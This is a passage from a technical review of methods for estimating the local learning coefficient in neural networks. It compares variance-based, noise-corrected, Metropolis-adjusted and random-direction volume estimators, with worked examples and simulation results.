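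As an estimator, the variance of the loss at β = 1 has about twice the spread it has at β = 1/log n. It also has a bias that can persist in singular models however large n becomes. WAIC, a criterion for predicting performance on new data, uses a similar-looking quantity at β = 1, the sum of the variances of the individual examples' losses. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2025) equates this sum with the variance of the total loss, but the variance of the total also includes the covariances between examples. In a regular ten-parameter model that can represent the data, the sum is about 10 and the variance of the total is about 5.

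Imai's second test used reduced-rank regression, with Watanabe's code and 100 simulated datasets for each case. Each cell shows the exact λ followed by the estimate.

| True rank | 1 hidden unit | 2 hidden units | 3 hidden units | 4 hidden units | 5 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 / 5.50 | 8 / 7.91 | 10 / 9.92 | 12 / 11.75 | 13.5 / 13.32 |
| 2 | | 10 / 10.01 | 12 / 11.75 | 13.5 / 13.30 | 15 / 14.65 |
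| 3 | | | 13.5 / 13.49 | 15 / 14.79 | 16 / 15.81 |
| 4 | | | | 16 / 16.02 | 17 / 16.79 |
| 5 | | | | | 17.5 / 17.35 |

Imai's text gives the size of each dataset as 10,000, but the table's caption gives 2,000. This hardly affects the interpretation, because the expected data noise differs by only 10% between the two sizes. The estimates are within 1% of the exact values when the number of hidden units matches the true rank. With extra hidden units, all ten estimates are 0.8% to 2.3% too low.

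In 200 model selection simulations at each sample size (10, 20 and 50 observations), sBIC performed about as well with these estimates as with the exact coefficients, and both versions outperformed WBIC.

A third test, on mixtures of binomial distributions, is harder to judge because the exact coefficients are unknown. Imai compares the estimates with two upper bounds from earlier work and notes that most fall between them, but a correct estimate should not exceed either bound. For four components fitted to data from a single component, the bounds are 2 and 1.25, and the estimate is 1.66. If the tighter bound holds for the flat prior that Imai put on the mixture weights, this estimate is at least 0.41 too high.

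Ferry and colleagues compared the estimators on LoRA, which fine-tunes a network by adding a product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix. One of their synthetic tests had 2,000 examples and an adapter of the same rank as the true update. With a Metropolis-adjusted sampler, the variance, mean-loss, two-temperature and line-fit estimators all agreed with the value for a quadratic loss in each of the four layers tested.

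### Why minibatches break it

Imai's formula requires the loss on the whole dataset at every sampled parameter setting. SGLD normally provides only the loss on a minibatch, which also varies with the choice of examples. The variance estimator can't separate this variation from real changes in the loss.

Suppose n = 10⁶, each batch has 500 examples, and the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1. The batch loss has a noise variance of 1/500 = 0.002. At β = 1/log n, the estimator multiplies this by (nβ)², or about 5.2 × 10⁹, so the noise adds about 10⁷ to the estimate. If λ is 1,000, the full loss varies along the chain with a standard deviation of 0.0004, while the noise in a batch loss has a standard deviation of 0.045, about 100 times as large. Batches of 100,000 would still add about 50,000 to the estimate.

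Running the chain longer doesn't help, because the variance estimate converges to λ plus the noise contribution. In the mean-loss estimator, the errors are as often positive as negative and average out, leaving a random error of about 3,200/√K after K steps, or 46 after 5,000. This makes the mean loss much easier to use with large networks, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) uses it for every estimate.

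Computing the loss on two independent batches at each parameter setting can remove the bias from batch sampling. The sampling errors in the two losses are unrelated, so on average they contribute nothing to the covariance of the losses along the chain. Changes in the full loss affect both, so this covariance is an unbiased estimate of Var[L_n].

The noise still makes the estimate less precise. In the example above, it adds a random error of about 10⁷/√M, where M is the number of independent parameter settings. At M = 50,000 the error is 47,000, which is tolerable if λ is a million but makes the estimate useless if λ is 1,000.

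Ferry and colleagues avoid measuring a variance. They fit a quadratic curve to the average losses at several temperatures and take its slope at β = 1/log n. This slope estimates the same quantity as the variance at that temperature, but it depends only on averages, so noise in the measured losses doesn't bias it.

### The noise-debiased estimator

Cai extends the idea of independent batches to any number of them, in an estimator called SIVE, the "shift-invariant variance estimator". At each of M retained parameter settings, SIVE computes the loss on N batches. Let S² be the variance of the M group averages, and let s_j² be the variance among the N batch losses at setting j. The estimate is

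λ̂ = (nβ)² [S² − (1/M) Σ_j s_j²/N].

Each group average has a noise variance of σ_j²/N, where σ_j² is the noise variance of one batch loss at that setting. Noise therefore raises S² by the average of σ_j²/N. Because s_j² is an unbiased estimate of σ_j², the subtraction cancels this increase on average, even if some settings are noisier than others.

Cai proves that the result is unbiased for the variance of the exact losses along the path the chain took, even if the chain has not converged. But the evaluation batches must be independent of one another and must not be used to move the chain, which rules out the minibatch losses that SGLD already computes. Before looking at the losses, the researcher must also decide which part of the chain to keep. The estimate can be negative, and replacing negative values with zero biases it upward.

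This guarantee covers only the measurement of the losses. The result can be interpreted as an LLC only if the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, the chain has converged accurately, and the temperature is low enough for the volume law to hold.

Cai first tested SIVE on two losses, u² and u²v², which both have λ = ½. The tests used nβ = 10,000 and a weak penalty (γ = 0.25). The chains used exact gradients, and Cai added noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each measured loss. Cai ran five trials of 100,000 steps each, discarded the first 30% of each trial, and measured the loss 64 times at every remaining step.

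| Estimate | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, with exact losses and the true minimum | 0.528 ± 0.006 | 0.398 ± 0.042 |
| Mean loss, with the lowest noisy average as reference | 11.0 ± 0.4 | 11.0 ± 0.3 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.83 ± 0.03 | 6.68 ± 0.09 |
| Variance, corrected (SIVE) | 0.576 ± 0.036 | 0.431 ± 0.096 |

The predicted noise contribution is 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25, which accounts for nearly all of the uncorrected variance. The second row shows why using the lowest measured loss as the reference is risky. The lowest of the 70,000 noisy averages is about 0.001 below the true minimum, and multiplying by 10,000 turns this into an error of about 10.

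The corrected estimates are close to the values a perfect measurement of these chains would give, but those values aren't always ½. For u², the finite step size raises the exact variance reading to 0.554 and the mean-loss reading only to 0.526, so the variance is about twice as sensitive to step size. For u²v², the logarithm in the volume law and the penalty lower the exact reading to 0.425, before any step-size error. With a step size ten times larger, the mean-loss reading for u²v² was 0.52 ± 0.12, but SIVE gave 3.07 ± 4.90.

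SIVE also needs enough measurements at each setting. With two measurements, it gave 1.83 ± 1.20 for u²v², partly because Cai replaced negative estimates with zero. With four, it gave 0.53 ± 0.42, and with 16 or more the standard deviation was around 0.1.

### Tracking a network through training

Cai then followed five small networks as they learned to classify MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. At every epoch (one pass through the training data), Cai started five SGLD chains from the current parameters. The penalty's width, 1/√γ, equalled the root-mean-square size of a weight. Each group of measurements consisted of 512 batches of 64 examples, and the chains computed their gradients on separate batches of 1,024.

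| Epoch | Mean-loss reading | Uncorrected variance | SIVE | Noise share of uncorrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55% |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 | 78% |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 | 59% |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell and SIVE rose in all five networks. SIVE reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 28% to 39% by the end of training. The uncorrected variance does not show this rise because its noise contribution fell from about 621 to 331 over the same period. The correction can therefore change the apparent direction of a trend as well as its size.

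It is less clear how the turn relates to the shape of the loss. Cai repeated the measurements at half, twice and four times the original penalty width. The fall and later rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width, but the values depended strongly on the width. At epoch 40, SIVE gave 65, 180, 463 and 840 from the narrowest penalty to the widest. The chains' typical displacement was within about 1% of the penalty width, the displacement that the penalty alone would produce. The loss therefore had little influence on where the chains went in most directions, so these values are not estimates of the LLC.

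The slope of the loss at a checkpoint can also contribute to the variance reading. Cai shows that if the loss is linear with gradient g, the variance reading is (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ and the mean-loss reading is minus the same amount. With a million examples, γ = 1,000 and a gradient of 0.001, that amount is 5.2, even though a linear loss has no curvature. Curvature reduces the effect. In the earlier example with h = 0.01, γ = 1 and w* 0.1 from the minimum, the slope adds about 0.00001 to the variance reading.

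To check whether slopes explained the late rise, Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss from the measurements, and the rise remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. The linear part and the remainder are strongly correlated along the chain, so the subtraction doesn't isolate the effect of curvature either. Cai describes SIVE as a diagnostic at a stated scale and notes that the evidence comes from a single network design.

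For a dataset this small, the correction may not be worth the computation. Each group of measurements used 512 × 64 = 32,768 example losses, while the exact training loss takes 60,000. Computing the exact loss at every second state of the chain would therefore use slightly fewer example losses and leave no measurement noise to subtract. It would lose little information, because consecutive states are similar.

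## Metropolis-adjusted Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 2019 to 2026

Cai's chains overestimated λ for the loss u² even with exact gradients and exact losses, because a Langevin chain with a finite step size converges to a slightly wrong distribution. Metropolis-adjusted samplers remove this error by testing each proposed move and rejecting some. Statisticians have used such samplers for decades, and Imai's 2019 simulations used one, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). LLC researchers have mostly used them as a reference for SGLD on small networks.

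### How a finite step inflates the variance

Let U(w) = nβL_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², so that the chain should sample the density proportional to exp(−U). In a quadratic direction U has curvature k = nβh + γ. A Langevin step multiplies the displacement w by 1 − ηk/2 and adds noise of variance η. The variance v stops changing when v = (1 − ηk/2)²v + η, which gives

v = (1/k) · 1/(1 − ηk/4).

The correct variance is 1/k, so the second factor is the inflation Cai computed, about 5% at ηk = 0.2. At ηk = 4, each step reverses the displacement without shrinking it and adds more noise, so the chain never converges.

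SGLD's minibatch gradients add further noise. If the dataset has a million examples and the gradient along one direction has a standard deviation of 1 across them, the settings Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks (η = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and batches of 500) give minibatch noise that adds about 5% to the injected noise. The variance along that direction rises by the same proportion.

A better integration scheme can reduce the step-size bias without rejecting proposals. Heber, Trst'anová and Leimkuhler (2020), in *Posterior sampling strategies based on discretized stochastic differential equations*, favour BAOAB, which gives the chain momentum and splits each step into five parts. With full gradients and a quadratic loss, BAOAB has no step-size bias in averages that depend only on the parameters. In their tests on a three-parameter classifier, with a million steps per run and 100 random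 seeds, its error was too small to separate from sampling noise, while SGLD had a clear error that grew with the step size.

### The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) keeps the simple Langevin step but treats it as a proposal.

1. From w, propose w′ = w − (η/2)∇U(w) + Gaussian noise of variance η.
2. Compute U and its gradient at w′ on the full dataset.
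3. Move to w′ with probability min(1, exp(U(w) − U(w′)) · q(w | w′)/q(w′ | w)). Otherwise stay at w and count it again.

Here q(w′ | w), the density for proposing w′ from w, is proportional to exp(−‖w′ − w + (η/2)∇U(w)‖²/(2η)). The ratio of the two densities is needed because the gradient makes some moves more likely than their reverses.

In a quadratic direction, everything inside the min apart from the 1 simplifies to

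exp((ηk²/8)(w² − w′²)).

MALA therefore rejects only moves away from the minimum, the moves that inflate the variance. With one parameter and ηk = 0.2, it rejects fewer than 1% of proposals, which is enough to remove the 5% excess.

The Metropolis correction makes the chain sample the penalized posterior at the chosen temperature, but it does not remove any bias from the penalty, the logarithm in the volume law or a wrong reference loss.

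### Step size and dimension

With several independent directions, the exponents add up. For d directions of equal curvature, the sum is nearly Gaussian when d is large, and the average acceptance rate at equilibrium is

2Φ(−(ηk)^(3/2) √d / 8),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Keeping this rate constant requires ηk to shrink as d^(−1/3). Roberts and Rosenthal proved the same scaling for a broader class of smooth densities in 1998. Their optimal acceptance rate is 0.574, which *Multilevel Monte Carlo for Scalable Bayesian Computations* (2016) also uses for its MALA runs.

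| Quadratic directions | ηk at 57% acceptance | Overestimate of λ without the test, at that step | MALA acceptance at ηk = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 17% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 3.3% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.027 | 0.7% | 5 × 10⁻²⁹ |

With a million directions, MALA needs steps so short that an uncorrected chain using the same steps would overestimate λ by less than 1%. If a 5% error is acceptable, the uncorrected chain can take steps seven times as large, but MALA would reject almost all steps of that size. This is because the acceptance test depends on the error in U summed over all directions, while the relative error in λ depends on the average error per direction.

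The standard scaling result assumes that the density is a product of many independent copies of one smooth density and that the chain has already reached equilibrium. The usual proofs also require the gradient to grow at most linearly. Degenerate minima can break these conditions. For example, the curvature of u²v² in u depends on v, and the gradient of w⁴ grows cubically. On w⁴, MALA rejects the overshooting steps that would make an uncorrected chain diverge, and it gets stuck.

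An LLC chain also starts far from equilibrium, at w*, where the loss is at its minimum in every direction and every proposal moves away from that minimum. For d equal directions, the exponent in the acceptance test is then about −d(ηk)²/8. With a million directions and the "optimal" ηk of 0.027, the exponent is −93, so the chain would never leave w*. It would have to start with ηk around 0.003 and take longer steps later.

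*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* uses the MALA acceptance rate to tune SGLD without rejecting any steps. It recommends computing the rate at about one step in twenty and choosing a step size that keeps the average between 0.9 and 0.95. The paper mistakenly says to increase the step size when acceptance is too low, when it should be decreased. The same acceptance rate also allows different errors in models of different sizes. By the formula above, 90% acceptance corresponds to an overestimate of about 6% with 100 equal directions and 0.25% with a million.

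When Lau and colleagues computed this rate for all their deep linear networks, the averages varied widely because they had tuned the step size for each size class instead of each network. They warn that a low rate may indicate a poor estimate.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and NUTS

A Langevin chain moves in a new random direction at every step, so it covers long distances slowly. HMC gives the parameters w a momentum p, which keeps them moving in a consistent direction for many steps, like a ball rolling over the surface U.

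1. Draw each component of p from a standard Gaussian.
2. Take a series of leapfrog steps. Each one changes p by −(√η/2)∇U(w), moves w by √η p, and changes p by −(√η/2)∇U at the new position.
3. Accept the end point (w′, p′) with probability min(1, exp(H(w, p) − H(w′, p′))), where H = U + ‖p‖²/2 is the total energy. Otherwise return to the start.

Exact motion would conserve H, and every proposal would be accepted. Leapfrog steps conserve H only approximately, and the test corrects for the resulting error. HMC with a single leapfrog step is identical to MALA, and both have the stability limit ηk = 4. Under assumptions similar to those above, the number of gradients per independent sample grows as d^(1/4) for HMC and d^(1/3) for MALA.

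The number of leapfrog steps is hard to choose because a short path loses the benefit of momentum and a long one turns back towards its start. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) sets the path length during sampling. It extends the path forwards or backwards in time at random, doubling the number of steps with each extension, and stops when continuing at either end would bring the two ends closer together. It then draws the next state from the points along the path in a way that preserves the target distribution. In the version that *Bayesian Inference with Latent Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) describes, doubling also stops if the integration error grows too large. In that paper's test on a simple density, NUTS needed about 91,000 gradients and HMC needed 500,000 for a similar effective sample size, with a neural network approximating the gradients in both cases.

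Software usually limits the number of doublings. A maximum depth of D allows 2^D − 1 leapfrog steps per sample, which is 1,023 at a depth of 10 (*Statistical physics of deep learning*, 2025). NUTS can also tune its settings during a warm-up period. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) adapts the step size toward an acceptance rate of 0.8 and fits a diagonal mass matrix, which gives each parameter its own inertia and so its own effective step size.

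*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) calls HMC and NUTS the gold standard for high-dimensional sampling, but cites several benchmarks, including some on Bayesian neural networks, where microcanonical Langevin dynamics outperformed them. The microcanonical method also needs full gradients in its usual form.

### Stiff directions and curved valleys

The stiffest direction limits the step size, and the softest direction determines how far the chain must travel. With a million examples, γ = 1 and a largest curvature of h = 10, k is about 720,000 in the stiffest direction. A direction with k = 10 still contributes 0.45 to λ̂, nearly the full ½. If ηk = 0.2 in the stiffest direction, the loss in the softer one takes about 360,000 Langevin steps to approach its equilibrium value. An HMC path that crosses the same direction takes about 940 leapfrog steps.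 Momentum helps because the number of leapfrog steps grows with the square root of the ratio between the curvatures, while the number of Langevin steps grows with the ratio itself.

A mass matrix can fully remove the difference between these two directions only if their curvatures stay the same wherever the chain goes, and near a degenerate minimum they change. For example, the low-loss region of u²v² is a cross whose arms lie along the two axes. With nβ = 10,000, the curvature across the u arm is 80,000 at u = 2 and 200 at u = 0.1, so the stability limit on η changes by a factor of 400 between these points. On the other arm, the stiff and soft directions are swapped. A sampler that visits both arms equally would estimate the same mass for u and v during warm-up, which would suit neither arm.

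ReLU networks have curved valleys of this kind around every active unit. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α leaves the predictions unchanged, but multiplies the curvature for the incoming weights by α² and divides the curvature for the outgoing weights by α². Moving along the valley to α = 2 changes the ratio between the two curvatures by a factor of 16. Lau and colleagues rescaled whole layers in this way and found that plain SGLD would have needed prohibitively small steps. MALA and HMC have the same limit on step size, because the acceptance test does not reduce the curvature in stiff directions.

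### Why the test needs the whole dataset

The acceptance test compares U(w′) with U(w), and U includes the total loss on all n examples. A minibatch gives only a noisy estimate of the difference. Even if the same b examples are used at both points, the noise in the exponent is nβδ/√b, where δ is the standard deviation across examples of the change in loss. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, reducing this noise to 1 takes about 520,000 examples, more than half the dataset. Even then, the noise can make the chain sample the wrong distribution.

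Heber and colleagues knew of no version of HMC that stays exact with noisy gradients. Stochastic-gradient HMC keeps the momentum but normally leaves out the Metropolis acceptance test.

A MALA step therefore needs a full pass through the data, or n/b times as many example gradients as an SGLD step with batch size b. With b = 32, the ratio is about 3 at n = 100 and 3,125 at n = 100,000. A NUTS path of 1,023 leapfrog steps needs 1,023 passes to produce one sample. In tests on a problem with a single-peaked posterior, *Multilevel Monte Carlo for Scalable Bayesian Computations* found that MALA reached about the same relative error after a given number of passes regardless of dataset size, so the computation needed for a fixed accuracy was proportional to n.

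MALA, the exact sampler, is more accurate than SGLD in the long run. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) shows that the error of an SGLD average shrinks at best as the inverse cube root of the number of steps, compared with the inverse square root for MALA. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes at least 1,000 times as many SGLD steps, but 100 times as many MALA steps. SGLD reaches the cube-root rate only if its step size gradually decreases. With a fixed step size, as in LLC estimation, the error stops shrinking once it reaches the bias. But in a logistic regression with three parameters and 1,000 examples, SGLD was more accurate than MALA during the first few passes over the data, and many passes over a large dataset are rarely practical.

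The Metropolis acceptance test adds little computing time on small datasets. In *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (2023), MALA and SGLD both took about 12 seconds to converge on a model with 600 parameters and 800 examples. With fewer examples, MALA was about three seconds faster.

### MALA and SGLD on the same network

Furman and Lau compared LLC estimates from SGLD and the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024). They used a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs, which has 850 parameters if every layer has biases. They drew the true parameters w* from a normal distribution and the inputs from a uniform distribution, and used the network's outputs as labels, without noise. Both samplers used β = 1/log n and a step size of 10⁻⁵, and SGLD used batches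 of 32 and γ = 1. Dataset sizes ranged from 100 to 100,000 examples.

Their plots show close agreement at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets. Lau and colleagues include the same experiment and call the agreement surprising because SGLD used minibatches for both the gradients and the average loss.

But the conditions were unusually favourable to SGLD. With noiseless labels, w* minimises each example's loss, so each example's gradient is zero there and minibatch noise nearly vanishes close to w*. In a network trained on noisy labels, gradients differ between examples even at the minimum. The reference loss is also known exactly, so the test can't detect errors caused by stopping training early.

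The step size was probably too small for the acceptance test to matter much. At n = 100,000, nβ is about 8,700, so a direction with h = 1 has ηk = 0.087 and an uncorrected bias of about 2%. At n = 100, nβ is 22, and the main risk is that the chains are too short. The loss in a soft direction with k = 1 takes about 100,000 steps to approach equilibrium. Two chains that start at w* with the same step size would both end before reaching equilibrium, and their estimates would be too low by about the same amount.

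The comparison is good evidence that minibatches did little harm in this network. It can't establish that either estimate equals λ, because nobody knows the network's exact λ. Exact values are known for deep linear networks, but Furman and Lau considered full-gradient sampling too slow for the largest of these, with 100 million parameters.

### NUTS on small networks, 2020 to 2026

Exact samplers have produced few LLC estimates for nonlinear networks. The estimates that Murfet and colleagues obtained with NUTS in 2020 probably describe networks whose hidden units are inactive. No exact sampler can fix this problem when the prior is very wide and nothing keeps the chain near w*.

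The same paper's second NUTS experiment estimates a learning coefficient from prediction error. In theory, the average error of Bayesian predictions on new data falls as λ/n when the model can represent the truth, so the slope of the error against 1/n gives λ. Murfet and colleagues trained a network, froze its early layers and sampled the 18 weights of the last two. In one linear case the slope was 9.7, although λ can't exceed 9 for 18 parameters. When they trained the network with minibatches instead of full gradients, the slope rose to 36.7. Errors in the frozen layers also shrink as n grows and probably account for much of the slope, so the slope is not an estimate of λ for the sampled weights.

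Carroll's *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* describes a 2021 master's thesis that used HMC to study phase transitions in small ReLU networks. As the true function changed, the posterior moved from one type of solution to another. The thesis identified these transitions from where the samples fell and did not estimate λ.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) took a similar approach and compared the result with a prediction. Its network has 18 parameters and compresses six features into two dimensions, then reconstructs them. Good solutions arrange the features as the corners of a polygon. The free-energy expansion predicts that the posterior should switch from pentagons to hexagons at about n = 600, because hexagons have a lower loss but a higher λ. NUTS samples from ten datasets at each n showed the switch between 600 and 700. Below n = 400 the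 polygons were harder to classify, so the comparison means little there.

This supports the free-energy formula at realistic sample sizes, but the paper's LLC estimates come from 500 steps of SGLD with full gradients. Some were negative at very degenerate points. The model has only 18 parameters, so a localized NUTS run at each of these points would have been a practical check.

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this kind of check for other quantities. In its hardest cases, with deep networks and large training sets, it compares plain Langevin, MALA, NUTS and preconditioned Crank–Nicolson, which uses losses but no gradients. Because these samplers move so differently, they are less likely to share an error than two Langevin chains with the same step size.

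### Physics-informed networks

In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (February 2026), David Barajas-Solano uses NUTS to estimate the LLC of networks trained to solve a heat equation. The loss is based on the squared residual, which measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation. The paper describes two hidden layers of 50 units but reports 20,601 parameters. With two inputs and one output, such a network has 2,751 parameters, while one with three hidden layers of 100 units has 20,601.

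Barajas-Solano ran two chains per estimate, with a warm-up period, on a fixed set of 256 points. The settings were β = 1/log 256, γ = 1 and a residual noise level of σ = 1. After training, the estimates were about 9.5 across batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, learning rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, and different initializations. Barajas-Solano concludes that all these runs lead to the same very flat region.

The estimate of 9.5 implies that the samples were far from the trained solution. With nβ = 46 and σ = 1, it requires a mean squared residual of about 0.41, compared with 0.0000185 for the trained network in the paper's main example. A typical sampled residual is therefore around 0.64, about a fifth of the root-mean-square size of the heat source in the equation. The volume law may not apply at such a high loss.

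The penalty is also weak enough to explain why the runs agree. At γ = 1, a weight that hardly affects the loss varies by about 1 during sampling, whereas weights in a layer with 50 inputs usually start training with magnitudes around 0.14. If the trained weights are of similar size, chains started from different solutions would sample nearly the same broad distribution and give nearly the same estimate, even if the minima had different LLCs.

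A smaller σ would keep the samples closer to the solution. The estimates were slightly higher than 9.5 with σ = 0.1 but often negative with σ = 0.01, and Barajas-Solano rejected the latter setting. There, the trained network's residual alone contributes 4.3 to the reference term that the estimator subtracts, so a useful estimate would require a more precisely trained network.

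## Volume from distances along random directions, 2020 to 2025

Exact samplers need many passes through the data before a chain has explored the soft directions. Another method measures the region around w* without a chain and needs less computation. It starts from the trained parameters, moves in a straight line in a random direction until the loss passes a cutoff, records the distance, and repeats with a new direction. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019; NeurIPS workshop, 2020) introduced this method for neural networks to study why training finds solutions that work on new data when so many other solutions fit the training data equally well.

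### From distances to a volume

Let r(u) be the distance from w* to the cutoff in the direction of a unit vector u. A narrow cone around u contains a volume proportional to r(u)^d, where d is the number of parameters. (The papers on this method write n for the number of parameters, but n remains the number of examples here.) Averaging over all directions gives

V = ω_d E[r(u)^d],

where ω_d = π^(d/2)/Γ(1 + d/2) is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The calculation has three steps.

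1. Draw d independent Gaussian numbers and scale them to a vector of length 1.
2. Find a distance at which the loss is above the cutoff, then bisect: test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the crossing, and repeat. Twenty halvings locate the crossing to within a millionth of the starting interval.
3. Raise each distance to the power d, average over the directions, and multiply by ω_d.

This counts only the points that one can reach from w* in a straight line without passing the cutoff, a set known as a star domain. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) made this definition explicit in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. The bisection step also comes from their paper and assumes that the loss crosses the cutoff only once along each line. If the loss crosses more than once, bisection can settle on a later crossing.

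Huang and colleagues compared ordinary solutions with "poisoned" ones. They made the poisoned solutions by adding a term to the training loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, an ordinary network and a poisoned one both reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 97.1% for the ordinary network and 28.2% for the poisoned one. With a cutoff of 0.1 and 3,000 random directions per solution, the estimated volumes around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

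Their network for another image dataset, also a ResNet-18, had 269,722 parameters. At that size, a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude in volume means that the distances differ by only about 9%.

### Unbiased, and almost always far too small

The average in step 3 is an unbiased estimate of the star domain's volume for any number of directions, but for a large network it is almost certain to be far too small.

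Suppose the excess loss is quadratic with curvatures h₁, …, h_d. The region is then an ellipsoid with half-axes R_i = √(2ε/h_i), and its volume is ω_d times their product. A ball of the same volume has a radius equal to the geometric mean of the R_i. But in high dimensions a random direction has a small component along every axis, so the curvature along it is close to the average of the h_i. Therefore r(u)² is close to the harmonic mean of the R_i², which is never larger than their geometric mean.

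For example, if the curvature h is 1 in half of a million directions and 0.01 in the other half, its average is 0.505 and its geometric mean is 0.1. A typical distance is then √(0.1/0.505) = 0.445 times the distance that would give the correct volume. Because volume scales as the millionth power of distance, the resulting estimate is too small by about 350,000 orders of magnitude.

The missing volume lies in rare directions. A point chosen at random inside this ellipsoid has about 99% of its squared distance from the centre in the soft half of the parameters, compared with 50% for a random direction. The chance of drawing a direction with a 99% share is about 1 in 10^350,000. The ellipsoid extends far enough in these directions to make the average correct, but random sampling will never draw one in practice.

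More directions hardly help. In this example, the values of r^d from different directions have a standard deviation of about 300 orders of magnitude. With 3,000 directions, the longest would recover about 1,000 of the missing 350,000 orders, and with a billion it would recover about 1,800. The spread of the samples therefore gives no hint of the size of the error. (Scherlis and Belrose derive a spread proportional to d when the curvatures vary by about as much as their average, but their formula for the variance has an extra factor of d. The correct spread grows as √d.)

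The forum post *Hessian and Basin volume* had already made a related criticism. The volume of an ellipsoid depends on the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), but in practice the random-direction estimate follows the Hessian's trace, the sum of the curvatures. The trace depends mostly on the stiffest directions, so it barely reflects the soft directions, which can change the determinant enormously.

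By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that is never negative has at most a 1 in 10^k chance of being more than k orders of magnitude too high. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat the estimate as a very secure lower bound.

### Preconditioning, KL divergence and a Gaussian measure

Scherlis and Belrose made three changes to the method. The first was to sample soft directions more often. They multiply each random unit vector u by a matrix P with determinant 1, giving v = Pu, and measure the distance r along v. Each sample then contributes (r/|v|)^d instead of r^d. Because P has determinant 1, this is equivalent to stretching the coordinates without changing the region's volume, so the estimate is still unbiased.

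In the two-curvature example, the ideal P multiplies the soft coordinates by √10 and divides the stiff ones by √10. The ellipsoid becomes a ball, so every direction gives the exact volume. For any quadratic loss, the ideal P is proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian.

The Hessian of a large network is too big to compute, so Scherlis and Belrose also precondition with its diagonal or with the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps for each parameter. They add a small constant before inverting, because some curvatures are zero. Every preconditioner gives a lower bound by Markov's inequality, so the largest estimate is the best.

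The second change replaces the loss with the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained network's predictions and the altered network's predictions. This divergence is zero at w* and positive wherever the predictions differ, so w* is always a minimum, even if training stopped early. The method therefore avoids the reference-loss problem that can make the mean-loss estimator negative.

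The third change deals with infinite distances. In a dataset of small digit images, for instance, some pixels are blank in every validation image, so the weights attached to them can grow without limit. Scherlis and Belrose measure the region by the probability that a random draw from the network's Gaussian initialization would land in it. Along each direction, they integrate the Gaussian density times s^(d−1) from s = 0 to the crossing, and this integral is finite even if there is no crossing.

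### Tests on three networks

The smallest test used a 4,810-parameter network that classifies handwritten digits. Scherlis and Belrose set the cutoff at a KL divergence of 0.01 and drew 3,000 directions for each preconditioner. The diagonal of the Hessian, a fast approximation to it, and Adam's squared gradients all raised the estimate substantially and by similar amounts. Adam's running average of the gradients themselves did less well.

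Scherlis and Belrose were surprised that the full Hessian, the ideal choice for a quadratic cost, gave almost the same result as no preconditioner. They suggest that the flattest directions at w* may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the region, although this doesn't explain why the diagonal works so well. Curvature at w* can predict length poorly. For example, in a direction where the cost is w⁴, the second derivative at w* is zero, so the added constant alone determines how far P stretches that direction.

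The other two networks were ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. Preconditioning with Adam's squared gradients raised the estimates for both. For most of the unpreconditioned samples, the improvement was several standard deviations, too large to match by drawing more directions. In the unpreconditioned run on the ordinary ConvNeXt network, one direction was so much longer than the rest that it determined the whole estimate, as happens with heavy-tailed averages.

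For Pythia, the estimated probability of drawing an equivalent network at random is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 39 bits per parameter. That is more than the 32 bits in a standard floating-point number. Either the estimate is still far too low, or training has moved the weights so far from zero that the initial Gaussian gives them very little probability. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

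They also repeated the poisoning experiment on ConvNeXt. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, with or without preconditioning. The difference was visible on held-out images and on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. But for much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed at about 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation and poison sets also diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose attribute this to poisoning first slowing down learning, which keeps the volume large, and only later leading to overfitting.

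### Does changing the cutoff recover λ?

The volume at a single cutoff doesn't determine the learning coefficient λ. When m = 1, log V(ε) is approximately log c + λ log ε, so one volume can't separate λ from the constant c. Suppose one minimum has V = ε⁵ and another has V = 1,000 ε⁶. The second has the higher λ, but its region is ten times larger at ε = 0.01. The first region is larger only below ε = 0.001. Scherlis and Belrose are interested in the volume itself because they want to compare whole regions at realistic tolerances.

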